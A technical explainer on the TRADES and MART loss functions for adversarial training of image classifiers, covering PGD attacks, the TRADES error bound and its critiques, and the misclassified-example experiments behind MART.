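# TRADES and MART: two loss functions for adversarial training, compared and combined with other defences

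## Adversarial training and how its success is measured

Adversarial training is a method for making image classifiers harder to fool. An algorithm slightly alters each training photograph to provoke a mistake, and the classifier learns from the altered version. TRADES and MART are two loss functions for this kind of training, formulas that score a network's errors and so determine what the network learns. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) proposed TRADES in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, and Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) proposed MART in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*. Both groups reported more robust networks than standard adversarial training produces. Robustness is harder to measure than it looks, and the size of those gains depends on how one measures it.

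### Adversarial examples and the threat model

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine learning system err. With images, the designer usually starts from a picture that the network labels correctly and adjusts the pixel values slightly until the network mislabels it. A person comparing the two pictures would see no difference.

"Slightly" needs a number. Researchers scale pixel values to run from 0 to 1 and measure the distance between two images by the largest change in any single value, the ℓ∞ distance. The ε-ball around an image x is then the set of all images within distance ε of it:

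$$B(x,\epsilon) = \{x' : \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon\}$$

(In this distance the "ball" is a cube, since each pixel value can change independently.) For small colour photographs, the usual ε is 8/255. Image files store each red, green and blue value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an attacker may shift each value by up to 8 levels. Some papers, including the TRADES paper, use 0.031, which is almost the same.

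The size of the ball is one part of a threat model, the set of assumptions under which a defence is supposed to hold. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, sort these assumptions into the adversary's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In most work on TRADES and MART, the attacker aims to cause any wrong label, can choose any point in the ε-ball, and has complete knowledge of the network, including its architecture and every weight. This last assumption, called "white-box", follows an old principle of cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works.

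This is a narrow notion of security, and Carlini and colleagues concede that it matches real threats poorly. An attacker could instead rotate the picture or swap it for another one. They argue that the ε-ball still makes claims precise enough to refute, and that a network that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. However, a network that scores well within the ε-ball may still fail against other attacks.

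### Training as a min-max problem

For each of K classes, a classifier computes a raw score $z_k$, or logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j(x)}}$$

The class with the highest probability is the network's prediction. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, looks only at the probability of the true class y:

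$$\mathrm{CE}(p(x),y) = -\log p_y(x)$$

The loss is 0.11 when the network gives the true class a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 when that probability is 0.1. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to make the average loss over the training images small.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, changed the problem by letting an adversary move first:

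$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in B(x,\epsilon)} \mathrm{CE}(p(x';\theta),y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the point in each image's ε-ball where the loss is highest. The outer minimisation is the training, which chooses the weights that keep this worst loss low. The formula is attractive because it comes with a guarantee that if the worst loss in an image's ball is small enough, no allowed perturbation of that image fools the network, whatever method the attacker uses.

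The guarantee holds only if one finds the maximum, and nobody knows how to do that efficiently for a deep network. The loss surface over the ball has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues therefore approximated the maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD) and trained on the images it produced. Standard adversarial training attacks each batch with PGD, computes cross-entropy on the attacked images, updates the weights, and repeats.

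### A PGD attack, step by step

One step of PGD takes the current image $x^t$ to the next one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B(x,\epsilon)}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_{x}\,\mathrm{CE}(p(x^t),y)\big)\Big)$$

For each pixel value, the gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises and how steeply it rises. The sign function keeps only the direction, plus or minus. Each pixel value then moves by the step size α in that direction. Finally, the projection Π moves any value that is more than ε from the original back to the edge of the ball.

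A toy image has two pixels, both at 0.500, and a network classifies it as "cat" or "dog". The cat logit is $30x_1 - 10x_2 - 9.6$, the dog logit is always 0, and the true label is cat. On the clean image the cat logit is 0.4, so the probability of cat is 0.60 and the loss is 0.51. The gradient of the loss is about −12 for the first pixel and +4 for the second, so the signs are −1 and +1. With α = 0.007, the step size that Zhang and colleagues used in training on small photographs, the first step gives (0.493, 0.507) and the probability of cat drops to 0.53. The second step gives (0.486, 0.514) and the probability drops to 0.46, so the network now classifies the image as "dog".

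The attack continues after a wrong answer because it is designed to find the highest loss in the ball, which may come much later. After four steps the image is at (0.472, 0.528). A fifth would take it to (0.465, 0.535), which is 0.035 from the start on each pixel and therefore outside a ball of radius 0.031. Projection moves it back into the ball, to (0.469, 0.531), where the probability of cat is 0.30 and the loss is 1.20. Further steps change nothing. The logits in this toy example are linear, so that corner is the point of highest loss in the ball. A deep network's logits are nonlinear, so PGD can stop at a local maximum with a lower loss. Real images also have far more values to change. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072, and the effects of thousands of small changes in well-chosen directions add up.

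PGD-k is the PGD attack with k steps. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which came before it, takes a single step of size ε. Zhang and colleagues trained their networks for small photographs with 10 steps and tested them with 20 smaller steps. Wang and colleagues did the same with different step sizes.

To test how close PGD comes to the true maximum loss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points in the ball around each of a handful of images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find a much higher loss. This was reasonable evidence for the networks they tested, but it did not settle the question for networks trained with other losses. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) later traced failures of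 PGD to two of its standard components, the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss.

### Measuring how far a prediction moves

Cross-entropy compares a prediction with a label. TRADES and MART also compare two predictions with each other, the one on the clean image and the one on the attacked image, and for this they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(x)\,\log\frac{p_k(x)}{p_k(x')}$$

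The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. In the toy example, the clean prediction is 0.60 cat and 0.40 dog, the prediction under attack is 0.30 cat and 0.70 dog, and the divergence is about 0.19.

This formula does not include the true label. If a network classifies a cat as a dog with the same confidence at every point of the ε-ball, the KL divergence there is zero, even though the cross-entropy is high. Much of the difference between TRADES and MART is in how they treat such cases.

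### Natural accuracy, robust accuracy and the upper bound

Natural accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the network classifies correctly. True robust accuracy is the share of test images for which the network correctly classifies every point in the surrounding ε-ball. True robust accuracy can never exceed natural accuracy, because the ball contains the unperturbed image.

Nobody can check every point of the ball, and random sampling is a poor substitute. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) point out in *RobustBench* that exact computation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, meaning that no efficient general method is known. In practice, researchers run an attack and report the share of test images that the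 network still gets right. "Robust accuracy" normally means this share, which can be interpreted only if the attack is named.

Robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. An attack that succeeds has found an adversarial example, so the image does not count as robust, but an attack that fails may have missed an adversarial example in the ball. A better attack can therefore lower the figure but can never show that it was too low. For example, the CIFAR-10 network that Zhang, Yu and colleagues released with their code has a natural accuracy of 84.92%. On the public table of attacks against it, its robust accuracy is 81.58% under the weakest attack, 56.61% under PGD-20 and 52.92% under the strongest, so its true robust accuracy is at most 52.92%.

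Running several different attacks and counting an image as robust only if it survives them all gives a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy. AutoAttack, the common test since 2020, does this with four attacks. Certified methods instead prove a lower bound, but Croce and colleagues note that these bounds often fall far below the real value, and they left these methods out of their benchmark.

The gap between measured and true robustness is widest under gradient masking, when a network's gradients do not point usefully towards nearby adversarial examples. PGD follows these gradients and misses adversarial examples that are still in the ball, so the measured robust accuracy is too high. Gradient masking can happen by accident. Croce and Hein describe networks whose logits are so large that the probability of the true class rounds to 1 and the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero.

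*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one machine learning conference and found that seven relied on masking. Its attacks broke six of the seven completely and one in part. Standard adversarial training was one of the two exceptions, and it kept 47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under these attacks. Wang and colleagues cite this result when they take adversarial training as their starting point. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) still ranks masking among the most common reasons why a defence looks effective but is later broken.

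### Datasets and networks

CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels in size, in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. The test set contains 10,000 of them. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images in the same format, but they are divided into 100 classes, which makes it harder. ResNet-18 is a convolutional network of 18 layers with shortcut connections that carry signals past some of them. WideResNet-34-10 is a much larger related network, with 34 layers and ten times the width of the basic design.

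Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images alone. Comparing a WideResNet trained with one loss to a smaller ResNet-18 trained with the other would therefore reveal little about the losses.

### The two losses

The original papers use λ in opposite senses. Zhang and colleagues divide the KL term by λ in their paper, but their code multiplies it by β, which is 1/λ. Wang and colleagues multiply theirs by λ. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (Wu, Xia and Wang, 2020) avoids the clash by using β for the weight in TRADES and λ for the weight in MART. A larger β makes the network more robust but less accurate, and Zhang and colleagues recommend values from 1 to 10.

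MART also replaces cross-entropy with a boosted version, which Wang and colleagues abbreviate to BCE (it has nothing to do with binary cross-entropy, which shares the initials). It adds a penalty on the most probable wrong class:

$$\mathrm{BCE}(p(x'),y) = -\log p_y(x') - \log\Big(1 - \max_{k \neq y} p_k(x')\Big)$$

For a single training image x with label y, the two losses are:

$$\text{TRADES:}\quad \mathrm{CE}(p(x),y) + \beta \cdot \max_{x' \in B(x,\epsilon)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

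$$\text{MART:}\quad \mathrm{BCE}(p(x'),y) + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\cdot\big(1 - p_y(x)\big)$$

TRADES trains the network to predict the correct label for the clean image and penalises the largest change in the prediction that PGD can find within the ε-ball. MART trains the network to predict the correct label for an attacked image x′, which PGD finds by increasing the cross-entropy. It also penalises the change in the prediction between the clean image and x′, most heavily when the network gives the clean image's true class a low probability.

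## The theory behind the TRADES loss

The TRADES loss comes from a theorem about two-class classifiers. Zhang and colleagues split the robust error into two parts, bounded each with a quantity that gradient descent can minimise, and then adapted the result to networks with many classes. The theorem does not cover this adaptation, so the loss that people train with rests partly on analogy.

### Natural error and boundary error

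In the two-class setting, the label y is either −1 or +1 and the network outputs a single score f(x). A positive score is a prediction of +1, so the product f(x)y is positive exactly when the prediction is right. The natural error is 1 minus the natural accuracy, and the robust error is 1 minus the true robust accuracy:

$$R_{nat}(f) = \Pr[f(X)Y \le 0], \qquad R_{rob}(f) = \Pr[\exists X' \in B(X,\epsilon): f(X')Y \le 0]$$

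A network can fail on an input in two ways. It may misclassify the clean input. Or it may classify the clean input correctly while its decision boundary (the points where f is zero) lies within ε, so that an attacker can push the input across. Zhang and colleagues call the probability of the latter the boundary error. No input fails in both ways at once, so the two probabilities add up:

$$R_{rob}(f) = R_{nat}(f) + R_{bdy}(f)$$

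The CIFAR-10 network released with the TRADES paper has a boundary error of at least 32.00%, which is the gap between its natural accuracy and its robust accuracy under the strongest attack. About two thirds of its known failures under attack are on images that it classifies correctly when they are unperturbed.

### A case where the two errors conflict

Lowering one of these errors can raise the other. In the paper's example, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Strips of width ε divide this interval, and the correct label alternates from strip to strip. With ε = 0.1, inputs from 0 to 0.1 are negative, inputs from 0.1 to 0.2 are positive, and so on.

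The Bayes-optimal classifier always picks the more probable label, which gives it the lowest possible natural error. Here it follows the strips exactly, so its natural error is 0. But every input is within ε of a strip with the other label. The input 0.25, for instance, is negative and has positive strips 0.05 away on both sides. An attacker can therefore change every prediction, and the boundary error and robust error are both 1. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong on half the inputs, so its natural error is 1/2. It has no decision boundary, so its boundary error is 0. Its robust error is therefore 1/2, the lowest that any classifier can achieve here.

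The example proves that the two goals can conflict, but it is weak evidence that they conflict for photographs, because in the example the correct label changes within the ball. If an attacker moves 0.25 to 0.32, the correct label becomes positive, yet the robust error still counts the answer "positive" as a mistake.

### Calibrated surrogate losses

Neither error works directly as a training loss. Each input contributes either 0 or 1, so a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the error unchanged and the gradient is zero. Training therefore uses a surrogate φ(f(x)y), which falls as the product f(x)y rises. Two common choices are the hinge loss, φ(α) = max(1 − α, 0), and the logistic loss, φ(α) = log₂(1 + e^(−α)).

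A surrogate is only useful if minimising it leads to the right predictions. Suppose that the label of some input is +1 with probability η. The expected surrogate loss of giving that input the score α is

$$C_\eta(\alpha) = \eta\,\phi(\alpha) + (1-\eta)\,\phi(-\alpha)$$

Let H(η) be the lowest expected loss over all scores, and H⁻(η) the lowest over scores with the wrong sign (zero included). The loss φ is classification-calibrated if H⁻(η) is strictly larger than H(η) whenever η differs from 1/2, so that a score with the wrong sign can never match the lowest expected loss. With the hinge loss and η = 0.8, the best score is 1, which gives H(η) = 0.4. The best score that doesn't predict +1 is 0, which gives H⁻(η) = 1.

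A convex loss φ is calibrated if and only if it is differentiable at 0 and has a negative derivative there, a result that *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (Bao, Scott and Sugiyama, 2020) restates from earlier work. The hinge and logistic losses both meet these conditions.

Calibration also gives an exchange rate between surrogate loss and mistakes. Set θ = 2η − 1 and let ψ(θ) be the largest convex function that stays at or below the difference H⁻ − H. Then, for every classifier,

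$$\psi\big(R_{nat}(f) - R^*_{nat}\big) \le R_\phi(f) - R^*_\phi$$

where $R_\phi$ is the average surrogate loss and the stars mark the lowest values that any classifier can reach. For the hinge loss ψ(θ) is simply θ. (In the example above, θ and the difference H⁻ − H are both 0.6.) A classifier whose hinge loss is within 0.01 of the minimum therefore has a natural error within 0.01 of the minimum too.

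### The upper bound

Theorem 3.1 in the paper extends this to the robust error. It holds for any calibrated, non-negative φ with φ(0) ≥ 1, any measurable f, any distribution of data and any β > 0. With β in place of the paper's 1/λ, it reads:

$$R_{rob}(f) - R^*_{nat} \le \psi^{-1}\big(R_\phi(f) - R^*_\phi\big) + \mathbb{E}\max_{X' \in B(X,\epsilon)} \phi\big(\beta f(X')f(X)\big)$$

The proof uses the decomposition to write the left side as the excess natural error plus the boundary error. The calibration inequality then bounds the excess natural error, which gives the first term on the right.

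The boundary error counts correctly classified inputs that are near the decision boundary. Zhang and colleagues bound it by counting every input near the boundary, whether or not it is classified correctly, which cannot make the count smaller. An input is near the boundary when some point X′ in its ball has a score of the opposite sign, so that the product f(X′)f(X) is negative. The usual surrogate losses φ fall as their argument rises and are at least 1 at zero, so they are at least 1 for any negative product. The average of φ(βf(X′)f(X)), taken at the worst point X′ of each ball, is therefore at least the share of inputs near the boundary.

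Dropping the correctness condition in the proof removes the true label from the penalty, but it also makes the bound count some inputs twice. A misclassified input near the boundary adds to the first term because the prediction is wrong, and to the second because the prediction is unstable.

Also, the left side is the robust error minus the lowest possible *natural* error. In the example with strips, no training can bring this difference below 1/2.

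### What "tight" means

The paper's abstract describes the bound as the tightest possible one that is uniform over all distributions and predictors. The support for this is Theorem 3.2, which adds the condition that φ(α) goes to 0 as α grows. Write P for the penalty, the last term of the bound. For every θ between 0 and 1 and every ξ > 0, however small, there are a distribution, a classifier f and a value of β such that the left side of the bound equals θ and

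$$\psi(\theta - P) \le R_\phi(f) - R^*_\phi \le \psi(\theta - P) + \xi$$

The left inequality is Theorem 3.1 rearranged. The right one shows that in this case the bound is almost an equality, so subtracting any fixed positive amount from the bound would make it fail for some data and some classifier. This result concerns only the worst case, and the bound might still be far too high for most datasets and networks.

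The worst case in the proof has two possible inputs, and at both of them +1 is at least as probable as −1. The classifier gives a negative score everywhere, so it has no decision boundary and its boundary error is zero. With a large enough β, the penalty is also close to zero, and the whole gap θ is natural error. The construction shows that the calibration part of the bound cannot improve, which was already known for ordinary classification. It does not show whether the penalty, which is the new part of TRADES, is close to the boundary error.

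Zhang and colleagues tested the bound on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They took only the 1s and 3s and trained a small convolutional network on them with the two-class loss, the hinge surrogate and ε = 0.1. An ordinarily trained network made no errors on this task and had zero loss, so they set both starred quantities to zero. They then estimated both sides of the bound on the test images with a 20-step PGD attack. The upper bound below is the sum of the robust error and the difference that they report.

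| β | Robust error | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.57% | 1.24% |
| 0.33 | 0.59% | 1.18% |
| 0.25 | 0.63% | 1.31% |
| 0.20 | 0.66% | 1.25% |

The differences are very small, as the paper says, at about 0.6 percentage points. But the errors are just as small, so the bound is roughly twice the quantity it bounds. The surrogate loss on clean images contributes less than 0.07 points to the bound, so nearly all of the slack is in the penalty. The experiment shows that the bound is informative for telling a 1 from a 3, which is among the easiest image classification tasks, but it is little evidence about CIFAR-10.

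### From two classes to many

For two classes, the theorem suggests minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\phi\big(f(X)Y\big) + \max_{X' \in B(X,\epsilon)} \phi\big(\beta f(X)f(X')\big)\Big]$$

The TRADES loss omits ψ⁻¹ to simplify implementation, according to a footnote, and uses β to compensate. The omission does little harm. With the usual surrogates, each term is at least 1 wherever the corresponding kind of failure occurs, so the sum is still at least as large as the robust error.

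CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so there is no single score and no sign. Zhang and colleagues replace φ with a loss for many classes, cross-entropy, in both places. They also move β from inside the loss to the front of it:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{CE}(p(X),Y) + \beta \max_{X' \in B(X,\epsilon)} \mathcal{L}\big(p(X),p(X')\big)\Big]$$

They list this step under the heading "Heuristic algorithm" and offer no version of the two theorems for it.

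In practice, the usual TRADES loss takes $\mathcal{L}$ to be the KL divergence. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, uses this form with β = 6. The cross-entropy between two predictions is their KL divergence plus the entropy of the first prediction, which measures how undecided it is. In the cat-and-dog example of the previous section, the clean prediction was 0.60 cat and the attacked prediction 0.30 cat. The cross-entropy between them is 0.86, of which 0.67 is entropy and 0.19 is KL divergence. The attacker cannot change the clean prediction, so cross-entropy and KL divergence lead to the same attack. When the weights change, however, cross-entropy would also push the network towards more certain predictions on clean images, while the KL divergence depends only on how far apart the two predictions are.

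The order of the two predictions in the divergence is also a choice. The original paper allows either order, and *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) uses the divergence from the attacked prediction to the clean one. In the cat-and-dog example, this order changes the value from 0.19 to 0.18.

Switching to the KL divergence does break the proof, even with two classes. The argument needs a penalty of at least 1 whenever the clean and attacked predictions disagree. Suppose that an attack moves the probability of the true class from 0.52 to 0.48. The prediction flips, but the KL divergence is only 0.003, or 0.02 after multiplying by 6. If another attack moves the probability from 0.99 to 0.55, the prediction stays correct and the divergence is 0.54. A small KL term is therefore compatible with a large boundary error. (Cross-entropy with base-2 logarithms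 would have kept the inequality for two classes, since it is always at least 1 when the predictions disagree.)

*THAT* (2021), which proposes a rival method, raises a different problem with many classes. It notes that the tightness result is specific to two classes, and argues that on datasets such as ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, contributions from many improbable classes dominate the KL term. This matters less for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and an entry based on TRADES still won a 2018 competition on small ImageNet pictures with 200 classes.

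### The training algorithm

Algorithm 1 in the paper turns the loss into a training procedure. For each batch of images:

1. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each pixel value of each image x, to get a starting point x′.
2. Take K steps of PGD from x′, with $\mathcal{L}(p(x),p(x'))$ as the loss that the attack increases.
3. Compute the cross-entropy on the clean images plus β times the penalty at the final x′, and update the weights to reduce the sum.

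On CIFAR-10, batches contain 128 images and K is 10. Every update needs a full attack first, so adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as long as ordinary training.

The attack would fail without the noise. At x′ = x the two predictions are identical, so the KL divergence is zero, its lowest possible value. The gradient is therefore zero too, and PGD would have no direction to move in. Standard adversarial training does not have this problem, because the cross-entropy with the true label normally has a non-zero gradient at the clean image.

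In the cat-and-dog example, the gradient of the KL divergence with respect to the cat logit is the attacked probability of cat minus the clean one. If the noise happens to lower the probability of cat slightly, each step lowers it further, and the attack ends at the same corner as before, with a probability of 0.30 and a divergence of 0.19. If the noise happens to raise the probability, the attack ends at the opposite corner, where the network is *more* confident in the correct answer (0.84) and the divergence is 0.16. Both corners are local maxima, and the random start determines which one PGD finds. A real network has thousands of inputs and a much less regular surface, so we cannot infer from this example how often training goes the wrong way, but Zhang and colleagues expect a more exhaustive search for the maximum to produce better defences.

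The true label appears only in step 3, in the cross-entropy on clean images. The penalty can therefore be computed for unlabelled images, which later work exploits.

Earlier methods also penalised the difference between two outputs. One of them, stability training, produced x′ with random noise instead of searching for the worst point in the ball. When Zhang and colleagues implemented it for CIFAR-10, the network's robust accuracy under PGD-20 was 0.15%. Adversarial logit pairing produced x′ with an attack that increases the loss on the true label, but penalised a different quantity, the distance between the two sets of logits. TRADES uses the same quantity for the attack and the penalty, as the theorem suggests.

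### The calibration objection

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, describe TRADES as an attempt at an approximately calibrated algorithm, but add that approximating a divergence term "leads to non-calibration of the TRADES objective". Robey (2024) repeats the point in a doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, which appeared online in September 2025. Both works make the point in part of one sentence and give no derivation.

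Calibration has a stricter meaning here than it did above. A loss calibrated for ordinary classification leads to few mistakes on clean inputs, but the objection is about mistakes at the worst point of the ball, where the quick test does not apply. According to Robey and colleagues, Bao, Scott and Sugiyama claimed that no convex surrogate is calibrated under attack for linear classifiers. In *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) dispute some of the earlier results and prove positive ones for several families of losses, under realisability assumptions (roughly, that at least one of the classifiers considered makes no mistakes even under attack).

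The objection is probably correct, though limited. The example with 0.52 and 0.48 shows that the KL term can be tiny while predictions flip, but it doesn't prove non-calibration, because a proof would have to concern the minimiser of the whole loss. It is less clear that the objection counts against TRADES in particular, because Robey and colleagues make the same kind of complaint about standard adversarial training, and support it better. They compare two outputs that an attacker might reach with ten classes. The first gives the true class 0.11, another class 0.09 and the rest 0.10 each. The second gives the true class 0.49 and a wrong class 0.51. Only the second is a mistake, but the cross-entropy is 2.21 for the first and 0.71 for the second, so an attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the output that is still classified correctly.

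Their remedy, BETA, attacks each wrong class separately by raising its logit relative to the true one, and keeps the most successful result. If one could solve these maximisations exactly, BETA would find an adversarial example whenever one exists. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them with a 10-step BETA attack:

| Training method | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, last checkpoint |
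|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.64% | 44.31% | 40.97% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37% | 44.54% | 44.36% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11% | 46.91% | 45.90% |

With ten steps, BETA matches the robustness of TRADES, has higher natural accuracy, and avoids most of the decline late in training. With 20 steps, it is more robust at a similar natural accuracy. (Natural accuracy is for the best checkpoint, the saved copy of the network that did best on held-out images.) However, BETA computes a separate perturbation for every class, which takes about ten times as much work per step on CIFAR-10. Its gains could therefore come from a better-founded objective, a more thorough attack, or both.

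### Does the penalty create part of the trade-off?

In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) object to the goal of adversarial training itself. They argue that it requires predictions to stay constant within the ball even though the true probabilities vary there.

Suppose that a blurry picture x shows a cat with probability 0.9, and that a nearby picture x′ shows a cat with probability 0.7. A perfect network would output exactly these numbers. The KL divergence between them is 0.12, so with β = 6 the TRADES penalty for this perfect network is at least 0.70. The network can lower the penalty by giving both pictures the same probability, and then at least one of its outputs is wrong. Standard adversarial training has the same flaw. Its robust error, in the form that Pang and colleagues use, compares the network's prediction at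 x′ with the true probabilities $p_d$ at x. They propose to compare both at x′ and call the result SCORE, for self-consistent robust error:

$$\text{Standard:}\quad \mathbb{E}\max_{x' \in B(x,\epsilon)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_d(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big) \qquad \text{SCORE:}\quad \mathbb{E}\max_{x' \in B(x,\epsilon)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_d(x')\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

The perfect network has a SCORE of zero, so under this definition accuracy and robustness no longer conflict in principle. In a one-dimensional test with known probabilities and 60,000 samples, a small network trained on the standard error learned the wrong probabilities, while one trained on SCORE came close to the true ones.

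Nobody can compute SCORE for real images, because $p_d$ is unknown. Pang and colleagues get around this by replacing the KL divergence with a true distance, which is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. The standard error and SCORE then differ by at most a constant C, the average of the largest change in the true probabilities within each ball. Reducing the standard error helps until it reaches C. Below that, the network is smoother than the true probabilities, and SCORE has to rise again. This happened in a toy problem where C was about 0.12. A further theorem extends the argument to TRADES. For any distance and any β ≥ 1, the TRADES error is between 1 and 1 + 2β times the standard error. This bound is loose at β = 6, where the upper factor is 13.

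Plain distances trained poorly, but the squared difference between the two sets of probabilities worked. Pang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 five times with each loss. Replacing the KL divergence in TRADES with the squared difference raised natural accuracy from 81.47% to 83.50%. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 49.14% to 49.44%, about as much as it varied between runs. Some of the natural accuracy lost with TRADES is therefore due to the KL divergence and brings no gain in robustness. It is harder to say whether over-smoothing is the reason, because the same replacement in standard adversarial training slightly lowered natural accuracy, from 82.46% to 82.13%, and raised robust accuracy by a point. The new loss also used a different learning rate.

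TRADES can reasonably be defended against this criticism. Its penalty discourages changes in predictions but still allows them, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The squared-difference version is still TRADES because it keeps the same two terms and the same attack. Pang and colleagues also accept that a trade-off remains when training data are limited, as they always are.

The redefinition also does not change how researchers measure robust accuracy. Pang and colleagues keep the usual test because counting mistakes gives the same result under both definitions if the most probable label is the same throughout each ball. The example with strips breaks this assumption. Under SCORE's definition, the example's Bayes-optimal classifier makes no mistakes, and the conflict that motivated TRADES disappears. For photographs and an ε of 8/255, the most probable label should almost always stay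 the same, but the probabilities behind it may still shift. The penalty's harm depends on the size of that shift, which Pang and colleagues say they cannot compute precisely in practice.

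## The experiments behind the MART loss

MART began with an experiment, unlike TRADES, which began with a theorem. By the usual definition, an adversarial example starts from an image that the network classifies correctly. But standard adversarial training attacks every training image, including those that the network already gets wrong. Wang and colleagues call the adversarial examples made from these misclassified images "undefined", and they asked whether such examples matter as much for robustness as the others do.

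### Splitting the training set

Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with standard adversarial training, using PGD-10 with ε = 8/255 and steps of ε/4. The trained network classified 87% of the unperturbed training images correctly. The other 13%, about 6,500 images, became the misclassified group, and an equal number of correctly classified images became the comparison group. The researchers then retrained the network several times, each time changing the treatment of one group and keeping standard adversarial training for all other images. They tracked robust accuracy on the test set under PGD-20.

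| Change to one group | Effect when applied to misclassified images | Effect when applied to correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, training on clean images | Robust accuracy falls sharply | Falls slightly |
| FGSM attack instead of PGD-10 | Hardly changes | Tends to fall |
| KL term added to the loss | Rises clearly | Rises less |

Earlier work had found that one can delete a small share of the training images without losing robustness. In this test, something similar seemed to hold for images that the network classifies correctly, but not for those it misclassifies. On the misclassified images, however, the weaker, single-step FGSM attack worked about as well as ten steps of PGD. Wang and colleagues concluded that, for these images, the choice of loss matters much more than the choice of attack, provided the attack still solves the inner maximisation "to a moderate precision".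 MART therefore keeps the ordinary PGD attack and changes what the network learns from the attacked images.

The experiment is suggestive, but the two groups differ in more than whether the network classifies them correctly. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the true class's logit has size 1 − p_y, so an image whose true class has probability 0.2 produces a gradient eight times as large as one at 0.9. The groups contain the same number of images, but the misclassified group probably supplies a much larger share of the training signal, so any change to it should have a larger effect. The misclassified images are also the hardest in the training set, while a subset of the correct ones may consist mostly of easy images. A third group, of images that the network only just gets right, would have helped to separate the effect of difficulty from that of misclassification.

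Misclassified images still train the network when they are left unperturbed, and fitting thousands of these difficult images in their clean form may teach it fragile features that a small perturbation can destroy. The sharp fall in robustness could therefore mean that attacking these images helps, or that clean training on them is harmful. Deleting the images from training would have distinguished these explanations.

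The evidence is also limited to one small network and one split, tested only with PGD-20. Wang and colleagues present the results as training curves, without repeated runs. The large effects, such as the damage from skipping the attack, are unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller differences, such as how much more the KL term helps on one group than on the other, are less certain.

### From counting mistakes to a loss

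Wang and colleagues turned these findings into a loss in two stages. They first wrote down a risk that counts mistakes, and then replaced each count with something that gradient descent can minimise. Let h(x) be the class that the network predicts for x, let x′ be the attacked image, and let 𝟙(·) be 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. For a correctly classified image, the risk is the usual one:

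$$R^+(x) = \mathbb{1}(h(x') \neq y)$$

For a misclassified image, they add a term that counts whether the attack changes the prediction:

$$R^-(x) = \mathbb{1}(h(x') \neq y) + \mathbb{1}(h(x) \neq h(x'))$$

The extra term would be redundant for a correctly classified image. There h(x) = y, so the prediction changes exactly when the attacked prediction is wrong, and the two terms count the same event. With one more indicator to switch the extra term on, a single formula covers both groups:

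$$R_{misc} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\mathbb{1}(h(x_i') \neq y_i) + \mathbb{1}(h(x_i) \neq h(x_i'))\cdot\mathbb{1}(h(x_i) \neq y_i)\Big]$$

The argument for the extra term is that the ordinary risk may be too hard to minimise on a misclassified image. The ε-ball contains the clean image, so the worst case in the ball is a mistake as long as the clean prediction is wrong. In the meantime, the network can work towards stability, which is an easier goal. But a stable prediction may be the same wrong answer throughout the ball. Dong (2023), in *The Enemy of My Enemy Is My Friend*, calls such alignment between misclassified examples unnecessary or even harmful, and bases a rival training method on this objection. The split experiment is evidence against the objection, since the KL term raised robust accuracy there.

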